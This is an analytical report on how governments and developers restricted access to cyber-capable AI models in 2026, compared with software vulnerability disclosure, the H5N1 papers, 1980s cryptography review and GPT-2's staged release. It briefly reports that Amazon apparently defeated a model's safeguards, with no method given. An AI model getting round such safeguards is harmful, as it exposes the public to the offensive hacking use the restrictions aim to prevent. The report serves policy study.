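On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for selected partners and for its own foreign employees. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company that its work on the government's concerns had "yielded significant progress". Fable 5 stayed offline, although Anthropic had designed it to be the safer of the two. This may have been because officials could vet every user of Mythos 5, while Fable 5 depended on safeguards that Amazon had apparently defeated. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available abroad again the next day with tighter safeguards.

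Also on 26 June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers that the Trump administration had approved. OpenAI and the administration described this as part of a review of cyber risks. After running its own tests, OpenAI said that the model did not cross the company's risk threshold and was better at finding and repairing flaws than at carrying out attacks. The restriction was temporary, and by August OpenAI was offering Sol as its general model.

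OpenAI cooperated but objected that this kind of government approval should not "become the long-term default". Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman who co-wrote a bill to regulate AI, similarly complained that political appointees were deciding company by company who got the newest model, with "No law. No process. No oversight." OpenAI wants fewer restrictions and would rather choose its own customers, as it does for its cyber models. But Trahan wants more regulation, so their shared objection is probably about more than self-interest.

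The approval process was also hard to contest. A hospital that was not among OpenAI's 20 customers could not know whether OpenAI had failed to propose it or officials had refused it, while a hospital that Anthropic turned away could at least argue with Anthropic. President Trump's June executive order set up testing before release, and Semafor called the reviews under it "nominally voluntary". The White House did not need to order OpenAI to do anything, because OpenAI had just seen Anthropic lose two models overnight.

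### Which public bodies had the model?

Access did not closely follow public responsibility or alliances. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 19 April that the National Security Agency (NSA) was using Mythos, although the Pentagon, which oversees the NSA, had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Two days later, another Axios *Scoop* (2026) reported that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which advises power plants, banks and other civilian organisations on their defences, had received a briefing but not access to the model. By July, CISA was using Mythos to search government code for flaws, according to Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Agency Is Using Anthropic's Mythos to Audit Government Code* (2026).

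| Public body | Position in spring 2026 | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| US National Security Agency | Using Mythos by 19 April | No change known |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Reportedly testing Mythos in April | No change known |
| CISA | Briefed, but no access on 21 April | Using Mythos by early July |
| US Treasury | Negotiating for access in April | Not known |
| Federal Reserve | No access | Still asking on 15 July |
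| UK AI Security Institute | Tested Mythos Preview in April | Reportedly without Mythos 5.1 in September |
| ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | No access; negotiations began in late May | Testing Mythos 5 by 10 September, without version 5.1 |

In April, an intelligence agency that works mostly in secret could study the model, while CISA, the civilian agency that tells water companies which repairs to make first, had to rely on Anthropic's briefing. CISA had lost more than a third of its staff and might not have had enough people to use the model well, but without access it could not check the briefing.

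The European Union waited longest for access. In May OpenAI offered the European Commission access to its new model, while Anthropic declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice (IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). At the end of the month Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Glasswing. The two sides then had to agree on terms, including how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems, according to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*. The export order interrupted these talks. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that when ENISA began testing, there was already a newer version that it did not have.

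The US government was therefore only partly to blame for the delay. ENISA had good reason to bargain over a foreign company's access to its systems, and Anthropic could have started the talks in April. Bailey said in May that Anthropic was willing to give British banks a trial, but that the matter seemed to be "caught up in the process" with the US administration. He could not explain why the process differed from one company to another. A smaller government had little chance of finding out when the central bank governor of a close US ally could not.

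### Speed and dependence

The main argument for confidential briefings is speed. If Bessent and Powell had waited for evidence that everyone could inspect, they would have lost at least a week, and a full public account of the flaws would have helped attackers. An official who hears a credible warning from the only company able to give it should usually pass it on.

The danger is regulatory capture, in which a public body comes to serve the industry it is supposed to oversee. This can happen without bribery, because officials who get most of their information from one company may come to share its view of the problem and of which solutions are realistic. In April an unnamed administration official told Axios that Anthropic was using "fear tactics" and its "cyber weapon" to find friends in government, and added, "They're succeeding" (*Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos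 despite blacklist* (2026)).

David Sacks, an investor who co-leads President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, made a similar charge on a podcast in June. He said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had come to Washington in April, "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon called Mythos", and got everyone very worried. Sacks accepted that the warning was partly true, since the model did have advanced hacking abilities.

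"Basically said" suggests a paraphrase, and people outside the meetings can't tell how fair it is because there is no public record of them. Anthropic had already warned publicly that Mythos could make cyberattacks "much more frequent and destructive", though it also presented the model as a tool for defence. Sacks was hardly a neutral witness. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) cites media reports that he persuaded Trump to delay the June executive order and dropped his opposition after the government's review period was cut from 90 days to 30. By then he had left his post as the White House's AI chief.

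Anthropic doesn't seem to have captured the administration in any simple sense. The Pentagon was fighting the company in court throughout, and the Commerce Department shut down Anthropic's best models within ten weeks of the bank meeting. But officials still depended on a company to tell them what was dangerous. In June, they apparently acted on a warning from Amazon rather than Anthropic, before the testing process in Trump's order could have started.

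This kind of dependence can distort priorities even if every briefing is honest. From late April the public could use GPT-5.5, which did about as well as Mythos Preview in AISI's simulated attack. Yet much of the official discussion that spring was about Mythos, whose developer had warned most loudly. By July central bankers had corrected for this. Bailey wrote that Mythos was no longer the only model of its kind, and Warsh told the Senate that he would not want to "just isolate Mythos". An agency with its own testers could have compared the models sooner, as AISI did.

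### What allies want

In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey take the perspective of countries without a leading AI developer. They argue that access to the best models is becoming part of a country's cyber defence, and that the June order proved another government can cut off that access within days. The Commerce Department published no criteria for its decision and at first made no exception for allies. French President Emmanuel Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that might become unavailable overnight.

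Woodward and Rogoyski do not think most countries can solve this by training their own leading models, because the cost rises too fast and the United States and China control about 90% of the necessary computing power. They recommend a mixture of measures instead, starting with negotiated guarantees of access. A guarantee would be of little use without published criteria. If Washington promises access "except where national security requires otherwise" without defining that exception, an ally still cannot plan on having access.

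The other options are weaker. A country can run a freely downloadable Chinese model on its own computers, where the US government cannot switch it off. The best of these in July, Kimi K3, completed AISI's 32-step simulated attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest American models completed it in six or seven. Kimi K3 also never gained full control in any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks. It might find many ordinary flaws, but it could easily miss those that an attacker with a stronger model would find. China could also restrict later versions.

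Woodward and Rogoyski concede that the danger is mostly in the future, since most successful break-ins still result from poor basic security. Their comparison with satellite navigation partly weakens their recommendation. European governments built the Galileo system at great expense, despite their alliance with Washington, because the United States could deny them GPS in a crisis and no promise to keep it available was fully credible. A written promise of access to an AI model might meet the same distrust, especially because a private company would have to keep it.

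Wider access also increases the security risk, because each additional agency with the model gives someone another opportunity to steal or misuse it. Bailey, who wanted access for British banks, still called some restriction "an important component of managing the risks". He argued that other countries should be included because banks are too closely connected for any government to protect only its own. An attack that stops payments at a large bank in London will also disrupt its partners in New York, no matter how early they got Mythos.

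## What does the secrecy around software vulnerabilities teach?

Programmers have argued for decades about who should hear of a security flaw first and how long everyone else should wait. Most of the industry settled on coordinated disclosure, which keeps a flaw secret for a limited time while the software's maker fixes it. This practice has a long public record, including leaks, which makes it the closest precedent for the secrecy around restricted AI models.

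### From private report to public record

Project Zero is a team at Google that looks for flaws in widely used products, including those of Google's competitors. Project Zero (2019) explains its procedure in a guide that it last revised in July 2025. Under the rules in force then, a flaw went through five steps:

1. The finder privately sends the maker a technical description, along with the date on which the details will become public.
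2. The maker tries to reproduce the flaw and decides whether it is real. If the maker refuses to fix it, Project Zero publishes the details without waiting.
3. The maker has 90 days to release a fix. Project Zero may allow up to 14 more if the fix is nearly ready.
4. Once the fix is out, users have 30 days to install it before Project Zero publishes the details. If the deadline passes without a fix, Project Zero publishes anyway.
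5. A CVE record, which often appears together with the fix, gives the flaw its public number.

The deadline is the part makers have liked least. For more than a decade before Project Zero existed, Google's researchers let the maker choose the date. Many fixes took over six months, and some never came. Without a deadline, the maker alone decides how long users go without knowing about a flaw, and it has little reason to hurry when no customer knows enough to complain. Google (2010), arguing for a 60-day limit, pointed out that users who know of a critical flaw can switch off the affected service or restrict access to it before a patch arrives.

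By July 2025 Project Zero had set a 90-day deadline for 2,131 flaws and had published 95 of them without a patch, so makers had met the deadline, including the extra 14 days, in 95.5% of cases. Since Project Zero introduced the extra days in 2015, makers have fixed about 85% of flaws within 90 days and another 12% in the following two weeks. This is a large improvement over the earlier decade, though not all of it is due to the deadline, because large software companies have also taken security more seriously for other reasons.

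Critics object that publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers. Project Zero answers that one flaw is usually only part of an attack, and that anyone skilled enough to build the rest could have managed without the report. This was a good answer when building an exploit took weeks of expert work, but it is weaker now that people with no security training can get one from a model overnight.

### Announcing a flaw without describing it

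In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial of announcing that a flaw exists before releasing its details. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team would publish the maker's name, the product, the report date and the deadline, but no technical details or code until the deadline (Willis, 2025).

The trial was mainly for companies that build on other companies' products. When a chip company fixes a driver, for instance, phone users are not safe until phone makers include the fix in their own updates, and the phone makers may not know there is anything to ask for. With an early notice, they know to ask. The notice also lets outsiders measure how long a fix takes to reach a user's phone, or notice that it never arrives.

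Willis called the notice "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". All complicated software has flaws, so an attacker learns very little from hearing that someone has found one in a particular product. Willis conceded that the notice brings unwelcome attention to makers who have no such customers to warn. Now that AI can search for flaws cheaply, a product's name may also be a slightly more useful hint than it was in 2025. But Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, so an attacker learns less from one more notice about the same product.

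### When many parties share the secret

Some flaws affect so many products that dozens of companies have to prepare fixes together. They then agree to an embargo, a promise to keep the flaw secret from everyone else until a set date. Project Zero normally declines to share its reports under embargo because it has seen embargoes cause leaks, slower patches and inconsistent choices about whom to include.

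The secrecy around Spectre and Meltdown, two families of flaws in the processors of most computers and phones, had all of these problems to some degree. A processor saves time by predicting which instructions come next and starting on them early. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the results, but traces remain in its fast memory, and a malicious program could use those traces to read other programs' passwords. Google's Project Zero told Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June 2017, and the companies planned to publish on 9 January 2018. The flaws became public after 216 days. By 2025, Google had granted extensions in only ten of 2,103 cases, and this delay was the longest among them.

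Microsoft, Amazon, Apple and the leading Linux developers knew about the flaws before the public did. According to The Wall Street Journal, Intel also told some Chinese customers, including Lenovo and Alibaba, before it told the US government. Intel later explained to Congress that it had seen no sign of anyone exploiting the flaws. Many smaller cloud companies and the developers of OpenBSD received no warning.

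The secret came out a week early. Linux developers work in public, and outsiders noticed them rushing through a large change to how the system protects its memory. In late December an AMD engineer wrote on a public mailing list that AMD's chips did not need the change, and gave a reason that hinted strongly at the flaw. The Register, a technology news site, described the problem on 2 January, and Google published the details the next day. The CERT Coordination Center, an American organisation that coordinates such disclosures, had received no warning. It first advised people to replace their processors, which was impractical for nearly everyone, but soon advised them to install updates instead.

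The Meltdown embargo gave the largest companies time to prepare, and no attacks came to light before publication. But three research teams had found the flaw independently, so a much longer embargo would have relied on every other finder handling it just as responsibly.

Microsoft has run a standing arrangement of this kind, the Active Protections Program, since 2008. It gives security companies details of flaws shortly before the patches come out, so that their products can recognise attacks from the first day. In May 2025 a researcher demonstrated an attack on SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents within an organisation, at a hacking contest in Berlin. Microsoft told the program's members about the flaws in late June and early July and released its patch on 8 July. It later found that attackers had been trying to exploit the flaws since at least 7 July. The patch was also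 incomplete, and later that month attackers broke into around 400 organisations, including the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons.

Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, which had run the contest, thought a leak from the program was the most likely explanation. The timing fits a leak, because attackers could not have worked backwards from a patch that did not yet exist. They could still have found the flaws themselves, or learned of them some other way after the contest. Microsoft blamed the attacks on groups based in China and investigated a possible leak. In August, Bloomberg reported that Microsoft had stopped giving sample attack code to members in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government, including China. A leak is still only suspected, but Microsoft evidently considered the risk serious enough to change the program's terms.

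In October 2026, news of two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, leaked before a fix was available. Researchers had found the flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models, and PHP released emergency patches on 21 October, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that many people feared attackers using AI would exploit the flaws before sites were repaired, and that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October attackers had broken into servers that a researcher had left vulnerable as decoys, but SC Media UK had found no reports of mass attacks. The leak was dangerous, but it also let website owners restrict access until their sites were safe, as Google had recommended in 2010.

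Big embargoes tend to fail because each additional organisation is another possible source of a leak. If each of 20 organisations independently has a 1% chance of leaking a secret, the chance that it stays secret is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. With 200 organisations, it is about 13%. Glasswing has about 200 partners, but its risk is lower than in this example because each partner mainly learns of flaws in its own code. However, all the partners share access to the model, and outsiders also gained access on the first day.

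Anthropic has since adapted its confidentiality agreements so that partners can share important information more broadly, a spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal, according to Tech Brew. She said partners had originally asked for the agreements. A power company may now hear of a flaw from another partner in time to act on it, but more people can also leak it.

### China's two-day rule

Since September 2021, China has required companies that make software or network equipment to report any flaw they learn of in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. The rule also restricts publishing flaws before a fix is available and forbids sharing unpublished details with anyone abroad except the product's maker.

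Two days is rarely enough time to fix a flaw, so the ministry usually learns of it before it is repaired. Researchers at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, reported in 2023 that such reports also reach the Ministry of State Security, which runs hacking operations abroad. In 2022, Microsoft suggested that the rule was probably one reason Chinese state hackers were using more zero-days. Outsiders can't easily confirm either claim, but the incentive is clear, because the reports would give an agency that hacks foreign computers a steady supply of unrepaired flaws.

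The ministry expects companies to report even the flaws they find in other people's products. In 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud discovered Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used logging tool, and privately told the American foundation that maintains the tool, as is normal in coordinated disclosure. The ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry as well.

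A government that learns of software flaws early can warn hospitals and power companies. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires a report within 24 hours, but only for flaws that attackers are already using. American law does not require every software maker to report its unrepaired flaws to the government. It does let agencies keep some of the flaws they find secret and use them for spying, after an internal review. The NSA, which had Mythos Preview before CISA did, must decide whether to disclose or keep any flaw the model finds.

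### Shorter deadlines for flaws that AI finds

Keeping a flaw secret for 90 days only helps if nobody else finds it in the meantime. Suppose there is a 3% chance each month that someone else does. The flaw then has a 91% chance of staying secret for three months. If better models raise the monthly chance of discovery to 30%, the flaw has only a 34% chance of staying secret for three months, but still a 70% chance of staying secret for one. These numbers are invented, but Anthropic reports that rediscovery is becoming more common as models improve.

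Anthropic has therefore shortened the deadlines it gives software makers to fix flaws. From January 2027, makers will have 30 days to fix a high- or critical-severity flaw and 45 days for any other, according to Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). The limit remains seven days if attackers are already exploiting the flaw. If a maker doesn't reply within 15 days, Anthropic will turn to an outside coordinator. It will still negotiate longer periods for software that is hard to update, such as the systems that run critical infrastructure.

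Project Zero also wants faster repairs. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) explains that it announced a new policy on 13 November because attackers with language models now find and exploit flaws so quickly that the old timeline is "clearly insufficient". But Project Zero disagrees with Anthropic about what should happen after a patch. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* keeps a 30-day wait before full details are published, so that users can install the fix first. Silvanovich argues that such a wait no longer means much, because attackers can work out the flaw from the patch almost immediately, and that it creates "a false sense of secrecy". If so, the wait mostly keeps defenders uninformed. It may still hold back less skilled attackers, but Silvanovich is probably right about the ones who do the most damage.

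OpenAI has made no comparable promise. Its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) does not commit to strict timelines, and the company usually waits for the software maker's consent before publishing a flaw. It may publish without consent in some cases, such as when the maker does not respond or attackers are already using the flaw. This policy is easier on makers, but it largely returns to the arrangement that Google's researchers abandoned.

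| Policy | Time allowed for a fix | When details normally become public |
|---|---|---|
| Project Zero, 2021 to November 2026 | 90 days, or up to 104 if a fix is close | 30 days after a fix, or at the deadline if there is none |
| Anthropic, reports made before 2027 | 90 days | 45 days after a patch, or at the deadline if there is none |
| Anthropic, reports made from 2027 | 30 or 45 days, depending on severity | 30 days after a patch, or at the deadline if there is none |
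| OpenAI | No fixed limit | When the maker agrees |
| China's 2021 rule | Two days to tell the ministry, no fixed limit for the fix | After a fix, with state involvement before then |

Anthropic acknowledges that shorter deadlines put more pressure on volunteers. It promises to include a suggested patch where it can and to agree on a pace before sending many reports to one project.

### Counting Anthropic's fixes

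Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws its models have found in open-source software. At first, an entry contains only a hash of the details. Anthropic adds the severity ratings once it has told the maintainer, and the project's name when the disclosure period ends.

Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck reviewed the ledger as it stood on 2 November 2026. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) breaks down the ledger's 7,349 entries: 217 marked fixed, 4,866 reported to maintainers but not marked fixed, 193 not yet reported, 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn. Only about 4% of the flaws that maintainers knew about were marked fixed. VulnCheck called the results "a staggering failure".

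Anthropic's own dashboard gives a better result, with 629 patches for 5,087 reported flaws on the same date (Anthropic, 2026). Cornelißen noticed that the 217 are the ones among those 629 that the ledger marks as fixed. The result can differ twentyfold depending on which figures are used.

| Calculation, using figures for 2 November 2026 | Share fixed |
|---|---|
| 217 marked fixed, out of 37,966 possible flaws that the models raised | 0.6% |
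| 217 marked fixed, out of 5,083 in the ledger that maintainers had heard about | 4.3% |
| 629 patched according to the dashboard, out of 5,087 reported | 12.4% |

The first calculation is the least fair, because nobody can patch a flaw before hearing of it, and many of the 37,966 may not be real. The last is probably closest to what maintainers have done, but Anthropic has not made this easy to confirm. Between early September and 2 November, the dashboard's count of patches rose by 208, from 421 to 629, while the number marked fixed in the ledger rose by only 15. Anthropic normally waits 45 days after a patch before it publishes details. That would explain why the newest patches are missing from the ledger, but not why older ones are, since all 421 patches counted by early September had passed that mark by November. Garrity (2026) had already complained in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts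 Are Starting to Trickle In* that the totals did not match.

Even an accurate ratio would be a poor measure of how good maintainers are at fixing flaws, because many of the reports are new. Suppose a program reports 100 flaws in its first month, 200 in the second, 400 in the third and 800 in the fourth. If maintainers fix every flaw after exactly two months, they will have fixed 300 of 1,500, or 20%, by the end of the fourth month, although they will eventually fix them all. More than half of the 4,866 unfixed entries were added to the ledger after early September. It would be better to take the flaws reported in one month and count how many had a patch 90 days later, much as Project Zero does.

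Still, the patch rate seems to be improving. Openwall (2026), which hosts security mailing lists, preserves the dashboard's figures for 22 May, which show 97 patches for 1,596 reports, or about 6%. By Anthropic's count, that rate has since doubled while the number of reports has tripled.

VulnCheck also misread the duplicates as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the flaws first. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), a duplicate in the ledger is a flaw that Anthropic entered twice. Garrity's September finding that maintainers had patched 18 flaws before Anthropic reported them is better evidence of rediscovery. Cornelißen points out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and promotes its products in the same posts. That may explain the sharp tone, but it doesn't make the counts wrong.

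The ledger also cannot measure Glasswing as a whole, because it leaves out the flaws that partners fix in their own products. Anthropic reported in May that Palo Alto Networks' latest release contained more than five times the usual number of patches, and Mosk found that Glasswing firms fixed reported flaws as quickly as before.

Anthropic had not replied to Infosecurity Magazine's questions when Poireault's article appeared. Its existing explanation was a shortage of people. In *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (October 2026), Anthropic said it had found over 29,000 possible flaws but had managed to review only about 6,000 by hand. According to the dashboard, patches lag behind the work because they take a long time to create.

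The dashboard also shows a less flattering delay in telling maintainers about confirmed flaws. Outside security firms had confirmed 6,009 findings as real by November, but Anthropic had sent maintainers only 1,862 reports that had gone through this check. Some of the other 4,147 are duplicates, but Anthropic admits that it has not yet reported many confirmed flaws because it lacks the capacity. The maintainers of that software know no more about these flaws than the public does, and no deadline protects them yet, because the deadline is counted from when the finder sends the report.

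The other 3,225 reports went to maintainers without that outside check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for everything. The quality of these reports varies. Daniel Stenberg of curl received 45 reports from Anthropic, and curl had published 34 of them by early November. Of those 34, it had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as minor and left nine undecided. Anthropic lists a much higher share of checked findings as real, 94.2%, but that figure covers only the 6,376 findings that outside firms reviewed, and it includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers do not intend to fix. Maintainers also consider the flaws less serious than Claude does. In September, among findings that both had rated, Claude had rated 91.5% high or critical and maintainers 51.3%.

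Cornelißen reports that since 26 October curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, because of the "avalanche" of reports it receives from all sources. Handling a report in private takes extra work, and the secrecy may not be worth it for a minor flaw.

Anthropic has not always kept to its deadlines either. In June, *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (Garrity, 2026) reported ten flaws that were more than 90 days old and still unpublished, with another 168 due within a month. On 16 November, a week after VulnCheck's review, Anthropic confirmed that some serious flaws had passed the deadline, but did not say how many. It gave their maintainers 30 more days, after which it will publish the flaws. Anthropic may have been right to hold back, since publishing hundreds of unpatched flaws at once could have been dangerous. But a deadline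 puts little pressure on anyone if the finder quietly lets it pass. Critics could tell that Anthropic had missed its deadlines because it had published them and kept a public ledger, whereas OpenAI has set no deadline.

### A capability has no patch

Coordinated disclosure depends on flaws being repairable. Until users have the repair, a full description of the flaw may help attackers more than users. Afterwards, the description does little harm, and other programmers can learn from the mistake. Secrecy can therefore end once users have the repair, and a disclosure deadline limits how long a slow software maker can prolong it.

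Secrecy about a model's skill at breaking into computers has no clear end point, unlike secrecy about a software vulnerability, which can end once the vulnerability is patched. If a tester finds that a model can take over a bank's network, the developer can't release an update that makes this finding safe to describe in full. The developer can add safeguards, but someone who steals the model may be able to run it without them. Banks can strengthen their defences, but no one can say when they will all have finished.

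The comparison holds for some secrets about models. A trick for getting around a safeguard, like the one Amazon's researchers reported in June, is much like an ordinary software flaw, because the developer can block it and then explain it. But the information gap created by restricted access concerns evidence about what the unrestricted model can do. That evidence stops being dangerous once freely available models can do the same, which Anthropic expected within 6 to 12 months. The date depends on what competitors release, though, so nobody can write it into a policy in advance the way Project Zero did with its 90-day deadline.

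Restricted AI models also have no equivalent of Project Zero. Google can publish a flaw in Microsoft's software against Microsoft's wishes because its researchers have their own copy of the software and found the flaw themselves. A developer that restricts its strongest model controls both the model and most of the evidence about it. AISI and METR come closest to being independent finders, but they see the model or the evidence only because the developer lets them, and Anthropic kept the right to redact what METR wrote.

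## What happened when dangerous research was withheld or delayed?

A recipe for a dangerous virus can't be patched, nor can a mathematical method that makes messages unreadable to spies, so secrecy about them has no natural end. Scientists and governments faced this kind of secrecy over cryptography (the study of codes) around 1980 and over bird flu in 2011, and OpenAI chose it for its text generator GPT-2 in 2019.

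### Bird flu, 2011–12

H5N1 is a strain of bird flu that rarely infects people, but by 2011 it had killed about 60% of those known to have caught it. That year two teams produced mutated versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for humans. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam sent his team's paper to the journal *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin sent his to *Nature*.

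The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of outside experts, what the journals should do. The National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) reprints the board's December 2011 answer. The board unanimously recommended publishing the general result but leaving out the methods and details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The advice wasn't binding, but the government agreed and passed it on. Board members later explained that the result was worth announcing because nobody had known whether H5N1 could ever spread between mammals, and governments could now prepare for a natural strain that did.

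The journals would consider cutting details from the papers only if there was a way to get the full versions to flu researchers and health officials who could use them. The government began looking for a secure system, but in March 2012 it told the board it had not yet found one, according to NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012). In the meantime, the papers' authors, the journals' editors and reviewers, the board and some officials had the details, but most of the people watching for dangerous mutations in the wild did not.

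The board met again in closed session on 29 and 30 March to consider revised versions of both papers. This time it voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's in full and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after some scientific corrections. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the reasons on both sides.

The majority thought that Fouchier's paper would not help anyone do harm soon, because the mutated virus did not seem to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. One author had clarified that ferrets died only when researchers put the virus directly into the nose or windpipe. The majority also expected the findings to help health officials judge which wild strains were dangerous, and feared that other countries would cooperate less with the United States if it withheld such information.

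The dissenters thought the paper could help an attacker immediately. The mutated virus had killed ferrets only when given directly, but so had its natural parent, which is often deadly in humans, so the mutated virus seemed to them just as harmful. They doubted the benefits would come soon, because flu surveillance was too slow to catch a new strain before it spread. Viruses in nature might also evolve differently, so looking for the laboratory's mutations could distract from more important ones. They accepted Kawaoka's paper because his team had used less virulent strains.

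One dissenter, Michael Osterholm, complained that the agenda and speakers were "designed to produce the outcome that occurred" (Maher, *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications*). The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had funded the research and drawn up the agenda, denied any bias. It replied that the board's task had been to judge the revised papers, not to reconsider its advice on the originals (*NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB*, published by CIDRAP, which Osterholm runs). *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

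The board had no system for giving the details only to people who might use them to protect public health, so it had to choose between giving them to everybody and denying them to nearly all of those people. Both the majority and the dissenters asked the government to build such a system, though it is hard to know how much its absence influenced the vote. Nobody is known to have used the papers to cause harm, which is mild evidence for the majority, but an attempt might never have become publicly known.

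### Cryptography around 1980

The US National Security Agency (NSA) breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. In the 1970s university researchers began publishing their own powerful encryption methods, and the agency worried that foreign governments would adopt codes it could not break. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) describes what followed.

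The first attempts at control were clumsy. In 1977 an NSA employee, writing from a home address, warned an engineers' association that presenting certain papers at its conference might break arms export law. A Senate committee found that he had acted on his own initiative. The conference went ahead, but professors presented some of their students' papers so that their universities would back the speakers legally. In 1978 the Patent Office ordered George Davida, a computer scientist in Milwaukee, to keep his encryption device secret or face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The order included no justification, end date or instructions for appealing. After public protests, the government withdrew it within months.

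The NSA also reviewed research grant applications to the National Science Foundation, a civilian agency. The foundation kept the right to make the final decision and told the NSA that it would not accept an objection without reasons. In 1980 the NSA objected to proposals by Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of the inventors of the RSA encryption method, because it thought that publishing the results would harm national security. The foundation funded both. Adleman's grant required him to show the foundation any results that might need to be classified, but limited any delay in publication to 60 days.

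A group of nine, including mathematicians, computer scientists and the NSA's chief lawyer, then looked for a compromise. It rejected compulsory review, partly because it could not judge how much secrecy the agency really needed. None of its work involved security clearances, so it had simply accepted the need for some restrictions as a working hypothesis. Instead it proposed a voluntary scheme:

1. Authors send a paper to the NSA when they send it to a journal.
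2. The NSA returns it promptly and explains any changes or delays it wants, as far as it can.
3. An author who disagrees can ask for a review by five people, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser.
4. The author and the journal remain free to ignore the result.

By 1982 about 46 papers had gone through the scheme. The NSA had raised concerns about two of them, and in both cases everyone involved accepted the solution. Davida, the only member of the group to vote against the scheme, objected that nobody could clearly separate basic research from knowledge useful for real codes, and that a voluntary system might lead to a compulsory one. The NSA, on the other hand, worried that a "blockbuster" discovery might get out before anybody could stop it, because journals received papers at the same time as the agency.

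The compulsory review that Davida feared never came, though the government kept restricting exports of encryption software into the 1990s. Researchers kept publishing, and banks and websites now rely on methods from that period. Wallerstein noted in 1982 that too much secrecy could damage national security, because businesses needed good encryption to protect themselves from fraud and sabotage. A National Academy of Sciences review published that year found more broadly that "security through secrecy" would discourage research and eventually weaken the country's technology, according to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996).

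Wallerstein doubted that other sciences could easily copy the scheme. Cryptography had a few dozen researchers, fewer than 100 papers a year, a technically skilled reviewer and very few problem papers. Work on the strongest AI models resembles cryptography in some ways, since only a handful of companies make them and a few government testers understand them well. But problem cases are common in AI, because nearly every new leading model is better at hacking than the one before.

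### GPT-2 in 2019

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually convincing text, in *Better language models and their implications*. The company declined to release the model because it feared that people would use it for fake news, impersonation, abuse and spam. Three of the seven people who wrote the announcement, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, later helped found Anthropic.

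The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. OpenAI first published only a version with 124 million. It then released versions with 355 million in May and 774 million in August, and the full model in November. OpenAI called this staged release, and intended the time between releases to let people study the effects of each version before the next.

OpenAI also shared the larger versions with selected researchers, and by August it had four research partners. Cornell University studied whether readers believed the model's text, the Middlebury Institute studied use by extremists, the University of Oregon studied bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied how to detect the model's output. OpenAI also wrote and published a non-commercial legal agreement for sharing models, so that other organisations could set up similar arrangements.

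By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five outside groups that had replicated GPT-2. That month, two master's students at Brown University who had never worked on language models released their own full-size version. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google provided, and argued that defenders needed such models to recognise machine-written text.

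When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had seen no working tools. The Middlebury researchers had shown that extremists could adapt it to write propaganda. OpenAI admitted it could not know of every threat. The finding also provides little evidence about the full model, because few people had been able to misuse it by then.

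Looking back after five years, Clark (2024) wrote in *Import AI 375* that the misuse OpenAI predicted did happen, but mostly much later and with far better models. Clark thought OpenAI had run too few experiments to support its warnings, and suspected that withholding the model had made others keener to copy it. One of Clark's examples, a model called Grover, fits this poorly. OpenAI reported in 2019 that Grover's makers had adopted a similar staged release, which suggests that some developers imitated OpenAI's caution while others opposed it.

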